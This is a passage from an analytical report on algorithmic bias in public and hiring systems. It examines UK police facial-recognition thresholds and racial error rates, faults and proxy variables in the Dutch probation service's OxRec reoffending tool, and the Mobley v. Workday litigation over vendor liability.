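| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

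At a threshold of 0.8, almost one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false match. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so an audit by race alone would have missed most of the problem. The false match rate was also lower for people aged 42 and over (0.1%) than for the younger age groups (2.2% to 5.2%).

The rate for white women at this threshold was 0.1%, so press reports said the system was almost 100 times more likely to produce a false match for Black women. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women is based on very few errors, and its standard error is as large as the rate itself. It is much more certain that a racial gap exists, since the laboratory calculated that a difference as large as the one between white volunteers and the others would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

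The ratio also makes worse settings look better. At 0.7, the false positive rate is 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women. That is a ratio of less than five, but a far larger share of searches for Black women produces a false positive than at settings where the ratio is higher.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test, but the algorithm then missed 8.1% of true matches. It failed to return the right person in 13.1% of searches for Black volunteers, 8.7% for white volunteers and 2.1% for Asian volunteers. A higher threshold therefore reduces false matches but increases missed ones, and with this algorithm both kinds of error differ by ethnicity. The best compromise in the table is 0.85. At that threshold the algorithm still found 97.4% of true matches, and the laboratory did not consider the differences in false matches between ethnic groups significant.

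Separate thresholds by race could narrow the gaps further. With a threshold of 0.8 for white people and 0.85 for Black people, the false positive rates would be 0.04% and 0.6%, and the true positive rates 98.7% and 96.8%. But the operator would have to guess an unidentified person's race from a photograph and apply a different threshold because of it.

A given similarity score from Cognitec's algorithm is weaker evidence for some groups than for others, whereas a given COMPAS score meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants. If police ran 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.8, and half of the women were in the database, the software would return the right person in about 497 searches and only wrong people in about 50. So 9% of the candidate lists would contain only wrong people, compared with about 0.1% for white women.

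The real error rates are probably higher than these. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, while police often have only a poor CCTV still. The PND is also about 100 times the size of the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

### Whose faces the false matches return

False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the number from each group depends on whom the police are looking for as well as on the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the combined effect by reweighting its searches to match arrest figures. The table shows who would appear as the top candidate when the right person is not in the database.

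| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top candidates, no threshold | Share of top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Applying a threshold reduces false matches for every group, but it makes the set of people wrongly matched less representative because it removes proportionally more of the false matches to white men. A threshold of 0.7 reduces the share of these searches that return anyone from 100% to 13%, and the share that wrongly rank a Black woman first from about 4% to about 1%. Some of the skew also comes from the test database, which, unlike the PND, had equal numbers from each group.

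### Police chiefs raise the threshold and lower it again

Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey, journalists who obtained NPCC documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold. Its documents record that this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them results of limited benefit, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

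At 25,000 searches a month, that fall means about 10,500 fewer searches with a candidate to follow up. The forces' complaint would be strong if most of those candidates were the right person, but the published figures don't show how many were. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of true matches. The fall in real searches was much larger, probably both because most of the lost candidates were wrong and because blurred or badly angled photographs score so low that the higher threshold excluded many correct matches. Checking a sample of the lost candidates against investigation outcomes would have given the police a much better basis for choosing a threshold.

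The Home Office and the NPCC have refused to disclose the current threshold, but their statements give some indication of it. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is present. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reaches that rate only at thresholds below about 0.8, where the false positive rate for Black women is about 10% or more. The Home Office says the bias at this setting arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

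More recent figures also suggest a low threshold. In the year to 31 March 2026, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match. These figures come from the police inspectorate, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The 74% is well above the 14% under the higher threshold and also above the earlier 56%, although changes in the quality of probe images could account for part of the rise.

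Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". His objection is serious, but missed matches can also harm people, because they may leave a violent offender unidentified. The weakness in the NPCC's position is that it measured how the higher threshold affected the number of leads, not the number of crimes solved.

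### Human review and the 2026 inspection

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every result. An operator and an investigating officer must both review a possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting on it. After the laboratory's findings, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of these requirements.

Nobody has published an error rate for these checks. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the operators' judgement. The checks are also difficult, because the software selects the strangers who look most like the suspect. Even good reviewers may leave the bias in place. Suppose they reject 90% of false matches for every group. In 1,000 searches per group at a threshold of 0.8, all for people who are not in the database, about 10 false matches would remain for Black women and 0.1 for white women. Errors would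 be much rarer, but the ratio between the groups would be the same. To narrow it, reviewers would have to reject a larger share of false matches for the groups the algorithm handles worst. Researchers have tested in hiring whether people correct biased suggestions.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which the Home Office had asked to examine these searches, reported in November 2026. Its findings undermine the claim that human review is a dependable safeguard. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that:

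- some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence and required further enquiries before officers acted
- some did not always look for enough supporting evidence
- in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action
- some users submitted blurred images or images containing several faces
- forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted
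- the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

Jones had told Parliament that the inspectors would look at whether there had been any wrongful arrests. The inspectors warned that the failings create a risk of wrongful arrests, but there is no count in the coverage. NPCC documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from PND searches. This is weak evidence that there were none, because an innocent person may never learn that a face search made them a suspect, and CaraComp reports that inspectors found police do not always log their searches. The documents also include no count of people whom police questioned and released.

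British police are known to have wrongfully arrested at least one man after a retrospective facial recognition search. The software mistook him for someone else of south Asian heritage, and officers held him over a break-in 100 miles away in a place he had never visited. Wilding and Booth describe the case in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* but do not say whether the search used the PND.

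Several of the failings have simple remedies that do not require the vendor to change the model. The software or the operator could reject unsuitable probe images, and forces could log every search and delete the photographs they have no right to keep. Better images would also raise the scores of true matches, so a high threshold would miss fewer of them.

### The response of regulators and government

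Police chiefs had known of the bias for more than a year before the Home Office published the test in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had heard about it only the week before. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for "urgent clarity". The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee local forces, said that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards, and that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

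The ICO also audited police use of facial recognition and found that forces met the expected standards in some areas but that compliance "remains inconsistent overall" (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). It asked for clearer senior accountability, better training and better records of where images come from.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced new legislation on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog to oversee it (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). A week later, the inspectors reported that there was still no comprehensive statutory framework for the technology, and that this made it harder for forces to know what safeguards they needed. Until the new law takes effect, the main legal duty affecting the choice of threshold is the Public Sector Equality Duty, which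 requires public bodies to consider equality in their work but does not set a maximum error rate or gap between groups.

### Replacing the algorithm

The PND used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which the company released in 2020. By the time the Home Office published the test, the current version was 5.9. A Cognitec representative told Biometric Update that several upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

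Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which evaluates algorithms that vendors submit, provide some independent support for this. Between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 submissions, the false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. Neither submission was version 5.9, and the laboratory's test covered only 5.5, so it is unclear how much an upgrade would have helped the PND. Still, a deployer that cannot retrain a model can ask the vendor for a newer one, and a contract that requires regular upgrades would make this routine.

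The Home Office chose to replace the software with an algorithm from another vendor, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same images as the Cognitec test. Idemia's scores are on a different scale. The lowest score for a true match was 3981, and the highest for a false match was 3051. At any threshold between the two, the algorithm found every true match and returned no false ones, so accuracy did not differ between groups.

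The proofs that arose from the COMPAS dispute do not apply to perfect prediction, which Idemia's algorithm achieved on these images. Facial recognition is more likely to achieve it than a reoffending score is, because whether two photographs show the same person is already a fact, while a defendant's future conduct is partly unpredictable.

Differences reappear outside that range. The laboratory lowered the threshold until the algorithm made errors, which allows a comparison with Cognitec's algorithm at a similar overall error rate.

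| Algorithm and threshold | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Idemia, 2010 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% |

Idemia's errors are spread much more evenly, and the differences by ethnicity in these two rows are not statistically significant. At a threshold of 2010, however, people under 42 had significantly more false matches than older people. When the laboratory raised the threshold to 7727, the algorithm found 95.3% of true matches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women, also a significant difference.

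Jones told Parliament that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". A Home Office spokesperson overstated this result by telling Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". Poor images and a database of 19 million faces may cause the scores for true and false matches to overlap. If so, police chiefs would face the same choice as in 2024, probably with smaller gaps between groups, and forces would have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold.

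The replacement was not yet live on 25 March 2026, when Jones said that police would test it "in the coming months" and then decide whether to roll it out more widely. The government has committed £26 million to the new national system. The inspectors found in November that the algorithm was still biased, which suggests that Cognitec's was in use during their inspection.

### The Essex Police pause

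Essex Police, by contrast, paused deployments of its live facial recognition system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The system scans people as they walk past cameras on police vans and compares them with a watchlist.

The force also commissioned a study from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past the cameras in Chelmsford. The system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to identify those who were Black, and it identified men more often than women. False matches were rare, but four of the six people it misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If misidentification were unrelated to race, a result at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

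The main finding concerns correct matches, so it affects people already on the watchlist. If the police want to find everyone on the list, the system's failure to recognise half of them is a larger problem than the fact that it recognises Black people more often. But this difference still makes a Black person on the list more likely to be stopped than a white person. Some experts told Wilding and Booth that adjusting the settings could correct this.

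Essex worked with its software provider to review the results and seek an update, revised its procedures, and said in March 2026 that it was ready to resume using the cameras. During the pause, the force missed any arrests the cameras would have produced. A single force could accept that loss for its own vans, but switching off face searches of the PND would remove a tool that every force uses, including to find missing people and identify the dead. Raising the PND threshold was a less drastic measure, and it lasted about a month.

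## The Dutch probation service's reoffending tool

OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. The Dutch probation service used it about 44,000 times a year when advising prosecutors and judges. In February 2026 the service paused the tool after government inspectors found that its software had miscalculated risk since 2018. The inspectors also objected to two inputs, neighbourhood and income, because these may act as proxies for ethnicity. Unlike COMPAS, OxRec has a published formula, and the probation service ran its own version of the software, so it could correct the calculation itself.

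### What OxRec predicts

Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The inspectors' report, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, lists the 13 inputs of the Dutch version:

- age, sex and marital status
- time in detention, conviction for a violent offence and earlier violent convictions
- education, employment, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood
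- alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

Each answer raises or lowers a total by a fixed amount, called a parameter. In the formula for violent crime, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. The tool converts the total into the chance of any new offence and of a new violent offence, within one year and within two. It labels the two-year risk of any offence low if it is below 30% and high if it is 50% or more. For violence, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%.

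Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the tool's developers to test it on data about 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. OxRec greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers scaled down everyone's prediction by the same factor without retraining the model. This kind of post-processing corrects the average but cannot make a tool better at ranking people by risk. OxRec scored a person who reoffended higher than one who did not 75% of the time in the Swedish data but only 68% of the time in the Dutch data, compared with 50% for random guessing.

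### How the estimate reaches a judge

When a prosecutor or court asks for advice on someone, a probation officer interviews them and works through a questionnaire on nine areas of life, including housing, finances and addiction. The officer then fills in OxRec, sees the result and is immediately asked for a final judgement of the risk. According to the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a government web page, the result appears in an appendix to the advice report, which goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. The Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate.

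Officers are allowed to depart from the estimate but must give reasons. In 2023 and 2024 their judgement matched OxRec's estimate in 78% of cases, though they may have reached many of those conclusions independently. Their training encouraged them to defer to the tool. Officers heard in a staff podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Some officers told the inspectors that OxRec could be decisive when they were in doubt.

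### The software faults

The Inspectorate found three faults in the probation service's code, all present since 2018:

1. **Swapped formulas.** OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for those who have not. The software used each for the wrong group, so it underestimated the risk of detained people and overestimated the risk of everyone else.
2. **Misclassified short stays.** The software treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained. Because of the swap, they then got the correct formula by accident. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong one.
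3. **A wrong number for drug misuse.** The parameter for any reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571. In this type of model, the correct value multiplies the rate of reoffending by 1.77 and the wrong one by 1.67. With no other errors, a drug user whose risk should be 50% would get about 48%, and a medium label instead of a high one.

The service also left out two variables from the original model, severe mental illness and migration background. The Dutch test had no data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The software scored everyone as if they had no such illness, so it underestimated the risk of people who did. The service dropped migration background because using it would discriminate directly by ethnicity. The software applied 30.75% of the parameter for migrants to everyone, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background.

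### How often the risk category was wrong

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did.

| Result of the service's software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
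| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error when the estimate was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when the estimate was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The press figures come from the first column. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) gives the share as approximately a quarter of recommendations. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". The underlying figure is just over 21% of simulated combinations of answers. The inspectors did not recalculate any real cases. The figure does not measure how often OxRec wrongly predicted reoffending, since some of its predictions would be wrong even with perfect software.

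The share among real people could be quite different, because the simulation gives a rare combination as much weight as a common one. Three of the four options for time in detention are six months or longer, so long-term prisoners probably count for far more in the simulation than in the service's work. The same is probably true of people with severe mental illness. The software underestimated the risk of both groups, so real advice reports may have contained a larger proportion of overestimates than the table suggests.

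The comparison also treats the original model, which includes migration background, as correct. Some of the 21% therefore comes from a deliberate decision to ignore ethnicity, which nobody proposes to reverse.

### Neighbourhood and income as proxies

Correcting the code would not settle the complaint about discrimination, because it concerns variables the software was meant to use. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht University, raised the complaint in 2020. He argued that the neighbourhood score could be a proxy for ethnicity, and also thought the tool's margins of error were wide. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* reports that he said nobody could rule out ethnic profiling, though he did not claim to have shown it, and that he recommended suspending the tool's use.

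The probation service replied that the Dutch version did not include a question about ethnicity. The minister responsible told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status. Neither reply rules out that the tool used a proxy for ethnicity. The Inspectorate found that the service had taken no steps in the following five years to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination.

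The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. It considers their use in risk profiling unlawful unless the organisation meets strict conditions, including showing that the variables substantially improve the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The probation service had not shown this.

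There is much less evidence of actual bias in OxRec than in COMPAS. ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates by race, but nobody has published such a comparison for OxRec. The concern is reasonable given what one can infer from the two variables, but the size of any effect on ethnic minorities is unknown.

Retraining the model without migration background could make the proxy problem worse. The developers fitted all the parameters together, with migration background included, and the Inspectorate says the proper way to remove a variable is to refit the model without it. If migration background is associated with recorded reoffending, refitting could shift part of that association onto neighbourhood and income. The service would need to test for this.

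### Why nobody noticed

No single person or body was responsible for the algorithms, and knowledge of them was spread across the three organisations that make up the probation service. The organisations tested OxRec before adopting it but never repeated the test, and they had too few software checks to detect a faulty calculation.

Officers could not easily spot the faults. They could not see the parameters or which answers had raised a score, and they often never learned whether the person reoffended. An estimate of 34% that should be 39% looks normal. The published formula did not reveal the errors either, because they were in the service's own code.

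Routine checks could have found all of these problems.

| Problem | Check that would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Work out a few test cases from the published formula and compare them with the software's results |
| Misclassified short stays | Inspect which formula the code selects for someone detained for five months, since the final score would look right |
| Wrong number for drug misuse | Compare every parameter in the code with the published value |
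| Missing mental illness variable | Compare the questionnaire with the original list of variables |
| Old Swedish data | Compare predictions with actual reoffending in recent Dutch cases |
| Possible proxies | Measure accuracy with and without them, and error rates by ethnicity |

Comparing predicted with actual reoffending could also have exposed the swap, but only if done separately for detained and non-detained people. In a single average, overestimates for one group would partly offset underestimates for the other.

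### The pause and what replaced OxRec

The Inspectorate told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. The state secretary for justice wrote in the government's response to the inspectors, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that pausing the tool responsibly had required careful preparation because it affected many officers' daily work.

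Officers still assess the risk of reoffending with the same questionnaire and their professional judgement. They no longer compare the result with OxRec, but a colleague may review it instead. The service still uses three other risk tools for male sex offenders, and the inspectors found no faults in the software for these tools.

Withdrawing the tool stopped the software errors at once and required no retraining, but it is less clear whether this reduced any ethnic bias. Officers still ask about housing and finances, and they now weigh the answers without a fixed formula, so the influence of those answers is harder to measure. A second officer may catch a careless judgement but may also share the first officer's assumptions. Nobody has published error rates for the new procedure.

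The harm from stopping the use of OxRec is equally uncertain. The service warned the inspectors that stopping would be very harmful to its operations, and the ministry says that OxRec makes advice more efficient and consistent. Neither has published figures for the extra work or loss of consistency that stopping would cause.

The ministry also says it cannot establish whether the faults changed past advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement afterwards. That is true of the advice, but the service may be able to check the scores. The Inspectorate notes that the service could have retrained OxRec on data it had collected since 2018. If those records include the original answers, the service could recalculate the scores and count how many people got the wrong category. DutchNews.nl reports that Jessica Westerik, the probation service's director, said she could not rule out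 that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the system, but thought it very unlikely. A recalculation would provide some evidence for judging whether she is right.

### The dispute over removing the variables

The findings prompted questions in parliament. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)*, Struijs (2026) asked how long the state secretary had known about the problems and why the service had not stopped using the faulty algorithms sooner. The pressure to stop using neighbourhood and income came from the Inspectorate, which had criticised the service for not removing them.

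Coenradie, a member of parliament for the right-wing party JA21, was worried about losing accuracy and asked Van Bruggen, the new state secretary, whether it was responsible to drop proven risk factors out of fear of "alleged discrimination" (*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). Van Bruggen agreed that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically associated with reoffending, and that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic. But the state secretary would not promise to keep them, and said the service would investigate and remove a variable only if it led to an unjustified distinction between groups.

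That rule is defensible, but applying it requires evidence that neither side has produced. A variable can be associated with reoffending and still add almost nothing to a model that already includes age, criminal record and drug use. The probation service said in 2020 that the neighbourhood score changes the estimate by only 0–2% on average. If so, removing the score would probably reduce accuracy very little, and the service would struggle to show that the score substantially improves the predictions. A small effect can still change the label of someone close to a cut-off, however. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for income, so the case for keeping income is harder to judge.

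As with COMPAS, the association may also partly reflect where police make arrests. If so, removing the neighbourhood score could make predictions of recorded crime slightly worse without worsening predictions of actual crime.

OxRec does not appear to be back in use. According to the Algorithm Register, it is "In development" and the service is repeating the Dutch validation. The ministry intends to bring the tool back once all the improvements are made, including any required by the EU's AI Act. It told parliament to expect an update in autumn 2026.

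## Mobley v. Workday and responsibility for hosted hiring software

Amazon started building a model to rate résumés in 2014, and within about a year its engineers found that it favoured men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the model had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down those containing the word "women's". The engineers edited the model to treat such terms neutrally but could not rule out other proxies for gender, and Amazon disbanded the team. Because Amazon both built and used the model, it could inspect, change or abandon it.

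An employer that screens applicants with Workday's hosted software can switch features on or off but cannot inspect or retrain the model behind them. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US lawsuit about who is legally responsible for bias in such software. A federal judge has ruled that Workday may be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, and has let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age discrimination claim. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

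### Derek Mobley's allegations

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. According to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), he says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that mirrored those of the contract job he was already doing there. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

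Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse and his 1995 graduation year, which are proxies for race and age. Many of the employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleges that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on these. He also claims that the tools learn from biased data and reflect employers' existing preferences.

The allegations were enough to start a lawsuit but are weak evidence of bias. The speed of the Unum rejection suggests that a program made the decision, but the program may have applied a simple rule the employer had set, such as a required licence. The run of rejections is also hard to interpret without other applicants' results. If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, someone would fail 100 times in a row only 0.6% of the time, but with a 2% chance this rises to 13%. Workday also says that Mobley and the four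 people who first joined him were not qualified for every job they sought, sometimes left out signs of their age, and received some interviews or offers.

### What the tools are known to do

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) gives the fullest public description of a Workday tool called Candidate Skills Match, quoting Workday's written answers. The tool extracts the skills listed in the employer's job posting and those in the applicant's résumé or form, then compares them. The employer sees a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a note that the score is pending or that the tool could not produce one. Workday says that customers can turn its AI features off or ignore them.

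There is less agreement about the Workday Assessment Connector. Mobley alleges that it detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday's lawyers told Judge Lin that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI tools, but offered no evidence. In July 2025, Lin ruled that the case also covers HiredScore, a screening product that Workday acquired in April 2024. Workday had called it "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, but Lin left arguments about the differences for later.

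Software that matches applicants to jobs by skill could disadvantage older applicants without using their age, for instance by missing a skill described in dated terms. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect in Workday's tools. Researchers have found bias in language models that screen résumés, but those results do not show how Workday's products behave.

### Why the judge treated Workday as an agent

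Federal job discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was neither, because it only supplied software. Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any theory of liability, and ruled on an amended version that July.

The claim that Workday was an employment agency failed. The statutes define such an agency as one that regularly "procures" employees for employers, and Lin read "procures" to mean finding candidates. Mobley had found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only after deciding to apply.

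The claim that Workday was an agent survived because the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview. Lin reasoned that if they delegate that function to another company, the company takes on the legal duties that go with it, whether it uses people or software. The ruling relied partly on *Spirt*, a 1982 appeals court decision that held a company liable as an agent when it ran an employer's retirement benefits using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin wrote that under Workday's argument, the benefits company could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that made the same calculation.

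Most software vendors would not be agents under this reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker plays no part in the decision. Workday's tools are different if, as Mobley alleges, they recommend some candidates and reject others using criteria the employer did not choose.

Workday's best reply was that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, without making the agents liable themselves. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Lin, had held in *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993) that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. Lin found that Workday had raised this argument too late, and also rejected it on the merits. *Miller* protected individuals with limited resources, whom employers could be expected to control, whereas Workday is a large company whose customers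 do not closely control its algorithms.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it unknowingly. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, then, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

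This is a strong argument about intentional discrimination, but Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims in the same ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, for which an employer can be liable without knowing how its tool works, so the gap in the law is smaller for them. The better argument for vendor liability on these claims is the practical one that an employer can stop using a biased model but only the vendor can repair it.

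The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. Lexis Legal News reported that Workday objected to the brief because it "advocates for Plaintiff" and gave the court no unique information. The federal government's later retreat from disparate impact does not stop private lawsuits like this one. An appeal is a greater threat to the agent theory, because the Ninth Circuit has not decided whether an outside vendor can be liable as an agent. The trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts.

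### The nationwide age claim

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. They must opt in, whereas members of an ordinary class action for damages are usually included unless they opt out. The judge first asks only whether there are substantial allegations that everyone faced the same policy. If so, the applicants' lawyers may notify other applicants. After the two sides exchange evidence, Workday can ask the judge to break up the group.

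The group covers people who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020, were 40 or over, and were "denied employment recommendations". To meet the last condition:

- Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
- the result must not have been a recommendation to hire
- Workday must have passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

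Workday first argued that the group had no members, because Workday's software does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin noted that the company's website advertised "job recommendations" and "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Even if the AI could not reject anyone on its own, giving an employer a "low" label for a candidate could count as denying that candidate a recommendation. Lin left the lawyers to work out whether "fair" or "good" would count too.

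Workday's stronger defence was that there was no common policy. Some employers switched the AI features off. Others might have ignored the labels, so the same label could end one application and not affect another. A tool that adapts to each employer's workforce could also favour older applicants at one company and younger ones at another. Lin answered that the group excludes people whose applications the AI never processed, and that statistics can show an overall effect even if some employers have no age gap. This was enough at a stage that requires only a plausible common question, but it would not be enough later if Workday produced evidence that its tools work too differently across employers for an overall figure to be meaningful.

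Workday also argued that mixing qualified and unqualified applicants would make the statistics unreliable. This concern is reasonable, because if older people more often applied for jobs they were not qualified for, a fair tool would give them lower scores on average. Lin accepted that problems like this might make it hard for Mobley to prove his case. But applicants seeking only an order to stop the practice do not have to show that they would have got the job, since the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms.

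### The 1.1 billion rejected applications

Workday told the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period the claim covers, and that notices could therefore reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that if widespread discrimination had occurred, that would be no reason to keep people uninformed.

The figure counts applications, not people, and Mobley alone accounts for more than 100. It includes applications from people under 40, applications to employers that had switched the AI off, and applications rejected by human recruiters. It also doesn't show whether the software is biased, because when an employer hires one of 200 applicants, the software records 199 rejections however fair the process was. To find an age gap, someone would need to know how many applicants of each age received each label, and no such figures are public.

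The number of people who can join is much smaller. Rejected applicants usually do not know whether an employer had switched on the AI features, so the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up three stages:

1. Applicants list the employers they applied to through Workday.
2. An outside administrator checks those names against Workday's list of customers that used the AI features. Applicants with a match may join the lawsuit.
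3. The lawyers ask the employers whether the software recommended each person who joined.

Lin approved a plan for the notices in December 2025, and the deadline for joining passed in March 2026. Joining does not guarantee a place in the final group, because applicants must still prove that Workday's AI did not recommend them. Employers also learn the name of anyone who joins, which may have deterred people who still hoped to work for them.

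### The 2026 rulings on age, California law and disability

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, treats the argument as weak and suspects that Workday's strategy is to fight everything and cause delay. But two federal appeals courts accepted the same position in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), noting that the relevant part of the statute refers to a person's "status as an employee", which an applicant does not have. Workday also pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. According to HR Dive, Lin wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments.

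Those two decisions do not bind courts in California, but the disagreement gives Workday a serious argument on appeal. In July 2026 Lin refused to let the company appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, finding that this would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can raise the question again after a final judgment. If Workday wins, that would remove the nationwide age claim without any court examining how the tools treat older applicants.

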